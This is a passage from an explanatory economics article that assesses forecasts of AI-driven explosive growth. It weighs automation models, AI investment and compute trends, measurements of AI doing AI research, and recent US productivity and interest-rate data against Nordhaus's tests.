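where K is now the amount of AI labour, L is human labour and f is the share of research tasks that AI does. If f stays fixed, every doubling of AI labour halves the right side, so more AI adds less and less. To keep s constant, f/(1 − f) has to rise by about 41% each time AI labour doubles. If AI starts with half the tasks, it has to do 59% of them after one doubling and 97% after AI labour has grown a thousandfold.

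Keeping up this pace requires AI to eventually take over nearly all research tasks, including those hardest to automate. If people always had to do a tenth of the tasks, because the law required it or because robots were too clumsy for laboratory work, the feedback would eventually weaken. A bottleneck doesn't necessarily prevent acceleration, but automation may not continue at the speed needed to sustain it.

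In GATE, a model by the research organisation Epoch AI, large investments make automation very fast. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that world output may grow by more than 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30% usually requires AI that can do 50% to 70% of tasks. The elasticity of substitution between tasks in GATE is about 0.6, so the model includes bottlenecks, though weaker ones than those of Jones and Tonetti.

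A rough calculation suggests that the effect on growth depends mainly on how quickly tasks are automated. At this elasticity, making 30% of human tasks free multiplies what the workforce can produce by about 2.5, if displaced workers move to other tasks and there are enough machines. This adds about 20 percentage points to annual growth if it happens over five years, but less than 2 if it takes fifty. In both cases the effect ends unless AI then takes over more tasks.

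Potlogea and Ho added three obstacles: AI companies capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and displaced workers never change tasks. With all three, growth was still 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation.

The speed of the growth GATE predicts is harder to believe. Its default settings imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about fifty times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project, and that output would grow by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho consider that growth forecast extremely unlikely and are not sure why the model's investment figure is so far above the real one. GATE leaves out the robots needed for manual work and the time firms take to adopt new technology, both of which would slow growth. It also leaves out TFP growth and doesn't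 allow software to improve as explosively as some researchers expect, both of which would speed growth up. GATE shows that partial automation could be enough for very fast growth, but it doesn't reliably predict when this might happen.

### Growth of 15% without an explosion

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, compare three possible futures for the United States up to 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper. In the paper's model, AI affects only cognitive work, such as management, professional and office jobs, which employ 62% of workers. The economy would grow by 2% a year without AI, and the elasticity between tasks is 0.5.

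The table shows what each scenario assumes about 2030 and what follows. The unemployment figures for the last two come from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All human tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
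| Cost saving where AI is used | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| AI use that replaces workers instead of helping them | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | nearly 12% |

In the extreme scenario, GDP growth reaches 15% a year by 2030. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults, and the typical answers about AI's abilities and use produced results close to the substantial scenario.

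Charles Jones co-wrote both this paper and the one that projects growth of 2.5% in 2075. The two results are compatible because the papers assume very different speeds of automation. In the extreme scenario, AI takes over roughly 9% of the remaining human tasks each year between mid-2026 and 2030. The rate is about 2.4% in the substantial scenario and 0.4% in the modest one. All three rates are on top of any other automation. Jones and Tonetti's historical rate is 1.7%, and their rate for the computer industry is about 4%.

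The paper's extreme scenario does not depend on growth that feeds itself. AI raises GDP, which pays for more research, but this adds only 0.6% to the stock of ideas by 2030. The model omits other feedback between research and automation, so it can't produce a growth explosion. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says that self-improving AI systems would probably drive the extreme scenario, but the model takes this progress as given, through an assumption about how much AI saves on each task. The feedback could be stronger, and Korinek and colleagues describe their estimate of its effect as probably a lower bound.

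Growth of 15% a year could therefore be temporary. If AI did all cognitive work for free, output would rise by about 60% before workers moved to other jobs or firms added other machines. It would double if all displaced workers found equally productive jobs, and rise about sevenfold once investment had restored today's ratio of capital to output. At 15% a year, a sevenfold rise takes 14 years. The economy would then depend on manual workers again, unless robots had taken over their jobs too.

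### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas (2026) argue in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that growth above 10% in rich countries is extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years, even though they expect AI's abilities to keep improving explosively. They consider 4% to 5%, more than twice the usual American rate, a more reasonable baseline. Over 15 years, an economy doubles at 4.7% annual growth and becomes ten times as large at 16.6%.

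They accept that standard growth theory allows much faster growth, but they argue that it would require all of the following:

- AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates, instead of on goods and services that still need human work or scarce materials.
- Someone buys the additional output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
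- AI automates research and makes technology improve explosively.

The condition about spending is another form of the bottleneck argument. Moll and Imas differ most clearly from the extreme scenario on the first condition. That scenario assumes that AI will do almost a third of all human tasks by 2030.

A decade of growth above 10% does not seem to require all five. It does not require explosive technological progress, which is a condition for growth that keeps accelerating. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% with almost no contribution from faster research in the wider economy. Binder calculates even faster growth for a fully automated economy using today's production methods. Automated research might be needed to make AI capable enough, but that is different from needing technology in general to improve explosively.

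Moll and Imas have bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. They could win even if their forecast was badly wrong, for example if growth reached 12%. In the extreme scenario, GDP per person would grow by around 15% in 2030.

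## What has driven AI progress and US growth since 2023

The forecasts differ mainly over how fast AI will take over work, which depends partly on whether AI keeps improving at its current pace. Much of its recent progress has come from companies spending more on chips, and they can't keep increasing that spending at today's rate for many more years. In the wider American economy, AI has so far raised investment much more clearly than it has raised productivity.

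### Money, chips and methods

AI models improve because companies use more computing power to build them and researchers find methods that need less of it. Computing power grows because companies spend more and each dollar buys more computing. Higher spending is a reallocation of resources, while better chips and methods are technological progress.

The computing power of the world's AI chips has roughly tripled each year. CBS News reports in *Data centers are unpopular* (2026) that Capital Economics, a research firm, expects companies such as Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to double their spending in 2026 to around $800 billion. If spending doubles every year, the total equipment bought eventually doubles every year too, and the remaining factor of 1.5 must come from more computing power per dollar. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending then accounts for 63% of the growth and more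 computing power per dollar for 37%.

This split is rough. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) warn that the big companies' spending totals include equipment unrelated to AI and omit some leased data centres. Spending may also have grown more slowly before 2026. If it typically grew by 70% a year, higher spending and better value each account for about half.

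Estimates of progress in methods vary far more. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, cites an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. Other estimates range from 1.5 to 10 times. The table shows how much each source contributes to overall progress, assuming spending doubles and computing power triples every year.

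| Yearly gain from better methods | Higher spending | Better chips | Better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 46% | 27% | 27% |
| 3-fold | 32% | 18% | 50% |
| 10-fold | 20% | 12% | 68% |

In every row, technology accounts for more than half of the progress. But companies also get better methods by putting more people and chips into research, much as the United States got TFP growth after the war by raising its research share. If the return to research is about 1, as the middle estimate implies, tripling research inputs each year is just enough to triple efficiency each year. If those inputs stopped growing and AI gave researchers no extra help, efficiency would be 2.1 times its starting level after one year and 3.2 times after two, instead of three and nine times. Much of the progress that looks technological may therefore also depend on spending that keeps rising.

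### How long spending can outgrow the economy

The Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, puts American spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment at about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. All other private investment is 16.1% of GDP, for a total of 18.6%. Housing is roughly 4 points of that, so business investment is about 14.6%.

The table shows how long AI investment would take to grow from 2.5% of GDP to three larger totals, if those totals keep their present share of GDP. In the table, GDP grows by 6% a year in dollar terms, close to its pace in the third quarter of 2026. The first growth rate for investment is Capital Economics' figure for the big technology companies in 2026. The second is the annual rate, after inflation, at which US investment in information-processing equipment grew in the third quarter, from Boston 25 News'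 *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). The last is Capital Economics' forecast for the same companies in 2027, when their spending would reach $1 trillion.

| Yearly growth of AI investment | All business investment | All private investment | All of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.8 years | 3.2 years | 5.8 years |
| 37% | 6.9 years | 7.8 years | 14 years |
| 25% | 11 years | 12 years | 22 years |

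At the 2026 pace, AI investment could outgrow GDP for only about three years before it matched all of today's business investment. The starting figure includes ordinary office computers, so AI investment alone would take slightly longer to reach that level. It could go higher if people consumed less or borrowed from abroad, but each further year would require a larger sacrifice. AI investment could also keep growing for longer if AI made GDP grow much faster. At 30% GDP growth, it could grow by 30% a year indefinitely without taking a larger share of GDP.

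Private investment excluding computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Furman reports that over the past year, construction of business premises other than data centres and power facilities fell by 13% after adjusting for costs, and construction of factories fell by 22%. The AI boom has put upward pressure on interest rates, which discourages other building, but it is not necessarily responsible for all of these declines.

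Investors will probably slow their spending on AI long before it takes up all business investment. Capital Economics estimates that if present spending continues, AI companies would need about $2 trillion in revenue by the early 2030s, which it considers very unlikely. The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* (2026) reports that large banks expect AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027 than in 2026. JPMorgan's economists expect only a "benign moderation".

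### If computing power grows more slowly

If AI investment stopped rising as a share of GDP but chips kept improving 1.5-fold a year, computing power would grow about 1.6-fold a year instead of threefold. How much this would slow AI depends on whether researchers could keep finding better methods with fewer additional chips.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) study such a slowdown in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure progress by time horizon, a metric devised by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds on half of the tasks that take a human expert two hours.

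In their model, the time horizon depends on the computing power used in training and on algorithm quality, and computing power also helps researchers improve the algorithms. Both the horizon and computing power grew at roughly constant rates between 2019 and 2025. From this they derive that the horizon's growth rate must be proportional to that of computing power. Using OpenAI's projections of its own computing power, they find that AI could become able to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability as much as seven years later than it would if the trend continued.

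Under this rule, the time horizon would grow at about 42% of its earlier rate once AI's share of GDP stopped rising. A horizon that used to double every four months would then double every nine or ten months. Progress would still be fast, but forecasts that assumed the old pace would soon be far too high.

The result depends on two debatable assumptions. The model assumes that AI can't speed up software research enough to make up for the missing chips, so it can't be evidence against that possibility. It also assumes that the horizon grew at a constant rate, which may not be true. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024.

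### Whether progress per unit of input is rising

If the time horizon doubles twice as fast while computing power keeps tripling every year, companies seem to be getting more progress from each increase in inputs. One would expect this if AI had begun to speed up its own development, but there are several other explanations.

METR's figures are uncertain for the newest models. A correction in March 2026 lowered some recent values by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, using an 80% success rate. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks, and in May 2026 it could say only that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. The tasks also come mainly from software engineering and machine learning. Soto and colleagues point out that AI companies are automating these fields first.

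A model's time horizon can also accelerate even when the underlying ability improves steadily. Suppose a model makes mistakes at a constant rate and fails a task as soon as it misses one of them. Its horizon is then inversely proportional to the share of mistakes it misses. If it catches 80% of its mistakes and that share rises by five percentage points a year, its horizon grows by 33% in the first year, 50% in the second and 100% in the third, and becomes infinite in the fourth.

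On the Epoch Capabilities Index, by contrast, the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Growth has been fairly steady since then. The best score rose from 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. The 2024 speed-up came a few months before OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, so a new method may have caused a one-time increase in the rate of progress.

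Rising inputs and better methods are enough to explain this steady pace. If computing power and software efficiency each triple every year, their combined effect grows ninefold, or slightly more than three doublings. On past trends, each doubling adds about 4.5 points, which gives about 14 points a year. This estimate matches the observed pace partly because the 4.5-point figure comes from the same index. Still, the index shows no sign of progress speeding up again since 2024.

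### How much AI research AI does

AI companies have begun to publish their own measurements of automated research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and people still supervise the work. The company had earlier said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026.

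OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

An outside test was less favourable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are a very small sample, but they suggest that agents find the engineering easier than good research.

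Anthropic's 26% figure gives a rough estimate of feedback, assuming AI does that share of research tasks for free and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Research output then rises by 35% if nobody changes tasks, or by 83% if researchers move to the remaining tasks. At 16 points a year, Epoch's index rises by about 8 points between February and August, so research output gains 4% to 8% per point, compounded.

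This is well below the 15% needed for progress to sustain its own acceleration if the return to research is 1, which supports Cunningham and colleagues' judgement that the feedback is not yet strong enough. If the return is 2, the upper figure is just high enough. But the estimate is probably too high, because supervised work still takes human time and research also needs chips for experiments.

### Why an S-curve looks like an explosion

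A rise from less than 1% to 26% in six months may not be the start of a much larger one, because many technologies spread along an S-curve, which levels off as it approaches a limit. The limit has almost no effect on the curve while the curve is far below it, so we can learn little from early data about where the curve will level off.

The table fits two S-curves to Anthropic's figures, treating the first figure as 1%. In one curve, AI can eventually lead all research, and in the other it can never lead more than 40%.

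| | Limit of 100% | Limit of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 1% | 1% |
| May 2026 | 6% | 7% |
| August 2026 | 26% | 26% |
| November 2026 | 67% | 38% |
| February 2027 | 92% | 40% |

Both curves pass through the two published figures, and they differ by less than three percentage points in between. An exponential curve through the same figures would pass 100% in November 2026, which is impossible for a share. Two measurements can't determine how fast a share will grow, so these curves aren't forecasts.

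Even if AI took over all research, the resulting acceleration could be temporary or sustained, and a company's published data would look much the same either way until the share was close to its limit. The company would probably also be buying more chips during that time, making it even harder to tell how much AI was contributing.

### What data centres add to GDP

The investment boom is easy to see in American statistics, but economists disagree about how much growth it has caused. Their estimates range from a small part of recent growth to nearly all of it, largely because they treat imports differently.

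If an American company buys a $1 million server from abroad, investment and imports both rise by $1 million. GDP includes investment but subtracts imports, so the purchase leaves GDP unchanged. Furman assumes that foreign suppliers provide 75% of the additional data-centre investment, including about 90% of the computers but only 10% of the construction.

In 2025 Furman estimated that data centres and related investment accounted for about 90% of GDP growth in the first half of the year. An analysis in Mint points out that such calculations do not deduct imported goods. If imports supplied 75% of that investment, the share would fall to about 23%. Capital Economics estimates that AI investment added 0.3 percentage points to growth in 2025, about a seventh of that year's 2.2%. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo puts the contribution much higher, at 1.3 points of recent growth, according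 to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026).

Soto and colleagues use official data to make their own estimate of how much AI-related investment contributed to growth, subtracting net imports of computers and parts. The contribution was meaningful from 2025 to early 2026 but varied a great deal. In quarters when imports jumped, they offset much of it.

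Furman's newer estimate also allows for effects on the rest of the economy. He used FRB/US, a model of the American economy that Federal Reserve staff use for forecasts, and added data-centre investment above its 2015–2022 trend. This extra investment began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. In the model, it raised GDP by only about 0.3% in total, or less than 0.15 percentage points of growth a year over a little more than two years.

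Rising share prices had a similar effect, because shareholders in AI companies felt richer and spent more. Together, the data centres and the stock-market gains raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by 0.3 percentage points. If both reversed, growth in the model would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second.

These effects come from higher demand, as people and companies buy more. Furman's calculation leaves out what the data centres produce once running. If investment stayed at 1.6% of GDP above its trend, the level it was due to reach by the end of 2026, the boost to GDP would level off at about 0.45%. If it kept rising by half a percentage point of GDP a year, the boost would reach 0.7% by the end of 2028. AI would have to make the economy more productive to raise growth by much more than this.

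### Output per hour and technology

American output per hour has grown faster since 2023. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, attributes this partly to workers having more capital and partly to higher utilisation, which means that firms run their machines for longer or employees work harder. Utilisation can raise growth only while it is rising, so economists subtract its contribution when they measure technological progress.

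The table gives Li's results for American businesses, in percentage points a year. The latest period ends in mid-2026.

| | 1996–2004 | 2005–2022 | Since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per hour | 3.3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| From capital and utilisation | not given | about 0.7 | 1.3 |
| From TFP | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

TFP accounts for only about a fifth of the recent increase in growth. More capital and higher utilisation account for well over half, and changes in the workforce for the rest. During the internet boom, by contrast, TFP grew by 2% a year.

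The newest TFP figures are weaker still. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* series shows TFP rising by 1.1% over the year to the second quarter of 2026, but falling by 0.42% after adjusting for utilisation. Statisticians have since revised output growth for that quarter upwards, but even if the whole revision went into TFP, the adjusted figure would still be about −0.2%. American technology probably didn't get worse. The adjusted series often jumps by more than two percentage points from one quarter to the next, and nobody can directly measure how hard people work.

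GDP growth then rose to an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, from 2.2% in the previous quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The earlier estimate for the third quarter was 3.4%. Before the revision, The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reported that output per hour was growing at an annual rate of 3.6%.

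These rates show how much the economy would grow in a year if it kept up one quarter's pace, which it rarely does. Output per hour rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The later revision to GDP might raise this to about 2.3%. Either figure is close to the 2.2% average since late 2019, so the strong quarter hasn't yet changed the trend.

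That trend began before generative AI. Output per hour grew by an average of 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, and much of the time since then passed before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI has had a small effect on productivity so far and that the recent pickup probably has older causes, though they expect AI to have large and lasting effects eventually.

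If AI were already responsible for faster productivity growth, the speed-up should be largest in the industries that use AI most. Among industries with high AI use, Li finds that professional services contributed more to growth than before the pandemic, but information, finance and education did not. Soto and colleagues find that productivity grows faster in industries where AI can do more of the work, but this was already true before generative AI arrived.

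Economists could be missing the start of a productivity boom. *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), a San Francisco Fed study by Abdelrahman and Foerster, uses a statistical model in which the economy switches between periods of high and low productivity growth. With data through 2025, the model put the probability that the economy was in a high-growth period at 57% based on output per hour, but only 21% based on total factor productivity.

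Abdelrahman and Foerster then ran the model with data ending in 1997, when the computer boom had already begun. The results were similarly mixed, with output per hour more encouraging than TFP. This comparison is a good reason not to dismiss AI because of weak TFP figures, but it would be more reassuring if it included investment booms that were not followed by faster productivity growth. The computer boom also faded within about a decade, so a repeat would be only a temporary acceleration.

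### The case that the gains have started

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, thinks AI has already made the economy more productive. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* reports his estimate that productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. He thinks firms are moving from an investment phase to a "harvest phase".

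This argument relies on what Brynjolfsson calls the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm with 100 workers assigns ten of them to reorganise its work around AI. The statistics count only what the other 90 produce, so measured productivity falls by 10%. When the ten return to their old jobs, measured productivity recovers, even if AI has not yet helped anyone. Any lasting gain comes on top of that recovery. Measured growth in a harvest phase can therefore be faster than the rate that will last, because part of it only reverses the earlier fall.

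Brynjolfsson's figures have not held up well. He used growth of 3.7% for the last quarter of 2025, but the official estimate published in February 2026 was 1.4%, partly because of a government shutdown. Mint's analysis estimates 2025 productivity growth at about 1.9%. The Decoder notes that he co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI, and that the spending boom could explain much of the growth he cites.

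Other economists have also become more optimistic. Imas had written in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that gains seen in individual workplaces were not yet visible in national statistics. In March 2026, after a large upward revision to the data, he wrote that they were beginning to appear. The later figures neither confirm nor rule this out, since annual growth of a little over 2% could include a modest contribution from AI.

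According to Mint, the share of American working hours that involve generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025, an increase of 1.6 percentage points. Workplace studies typically find that AI makes people 15% to 30% more productive. Multiplying that increase by these gains suggests that AI contributed an extra 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points of productivity growth. According to the analysis, this is almost certainly too high, because people don't use all the time they save to produce more.

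If people used today's AI in every working hour and became 30% more productive, output would rise by 30% once. Spread over ten years, that gain would add about 2.7 percentage points to annual growth, and growth would then return to its earlier rate. A larger or longer acceleration would require better AI, or firms that reorganise their work around it.

Most firms show little sign yet of having done so. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed American executives and found that many firms use AI but few use it intensively. Executives believe AI has made their firms more productive, but the measured gains are smaller than they perceive. They also report that the gains come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs.

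### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus, who tested Baumol's theory on American industries, also proposed a way to look for an approaching growth explosion before it shows up in GDP. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), he considers an economy in which computers and software become steadily cheaper. Growth in this economy eventually accelerates if computers and software can readily replace other inputs.

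In that case, capital should start growing faster than output and earning a rising share of income well before growth becomes explosive. Wages should also start rising faster before then, because each worker has more and more capital to work with, even though workers' share of total income falls.

Nordhaus concluded in a 2021 paper in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* that an explosion was not near. Futurism reports that the data at the time met only two of his seven conditions. Those two were the growing shares of capital in income and of information technology in the capital stock, and both were growing so slowly that they would take about a century to reach the levels an explosion requires.

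The table compares six of the tests with recent American data. These measures differ somewhat from the ones Nordhaus used, so the comparison is only a rough update.

| Sign of an approaching explosion | Nordhaus's finding | Recent data |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth rises | It was falling | 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% in 2007–2019 |
| Capital earns a growing share of income | Yes, slowly | Labour's share was 53.0% in late 2026, the lowest since 1947 |
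| Capital grows faster than output | No | Capital grew 3.0% and output 2.4% in the year to mid-2026 |
| Capital goods become cheaper at a rising rate | No, except for computers | Computing power became cheaper, but memory chips became dearer |
| Information technology dominates capital | Its share was rising slowly | It makes up about 13% of private investment |
| Wage growth rises | It was falling | Hourly pay rose 1.0% after inflation in the year to late 2026 |

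More of the signs point to an acceleration now than when Nordhaus wrote, but none is close to what an explosion would produce. If labour's share of income fell by half a percentage point a year, it would take another century to reach zero. Capital has grown faster than output partly because of the AI investment boom, and it would have done so even if that investment was a mistake. Wages are the clearest evidence against an approaching explosion, since hourly pay has grown only about half as fast as output per hour.

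The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates Nordhaus's tests and adds others, including real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. If people expect to be much richer soon, they have little reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more. A standard formula for the real interest rate is

r = ρ + θg

where g is the expected growth of consumption per person, ρ measures impatience, and θ measures how strongly people prefer to keep their consumption steady. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, expected growth of 2% implies a real interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 30% implies a rate of 31%.

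In September 2026 the Federal Reserve's main interest rate was between 3.5% and 3.75%, and inflation was 3.7%, so the real short-term rate was about zero. Long-term rates would be a better test of whether people expect explosive growth, because the central bank sets short-term rates and people may expect such growth only in later decades. Mortgage rates near 7% are also far below what most lenders would demand if they expected explosive growth within the life of the loan. Investors could be wrong, or could expect AI companies to prosper without making everyone else much richer.
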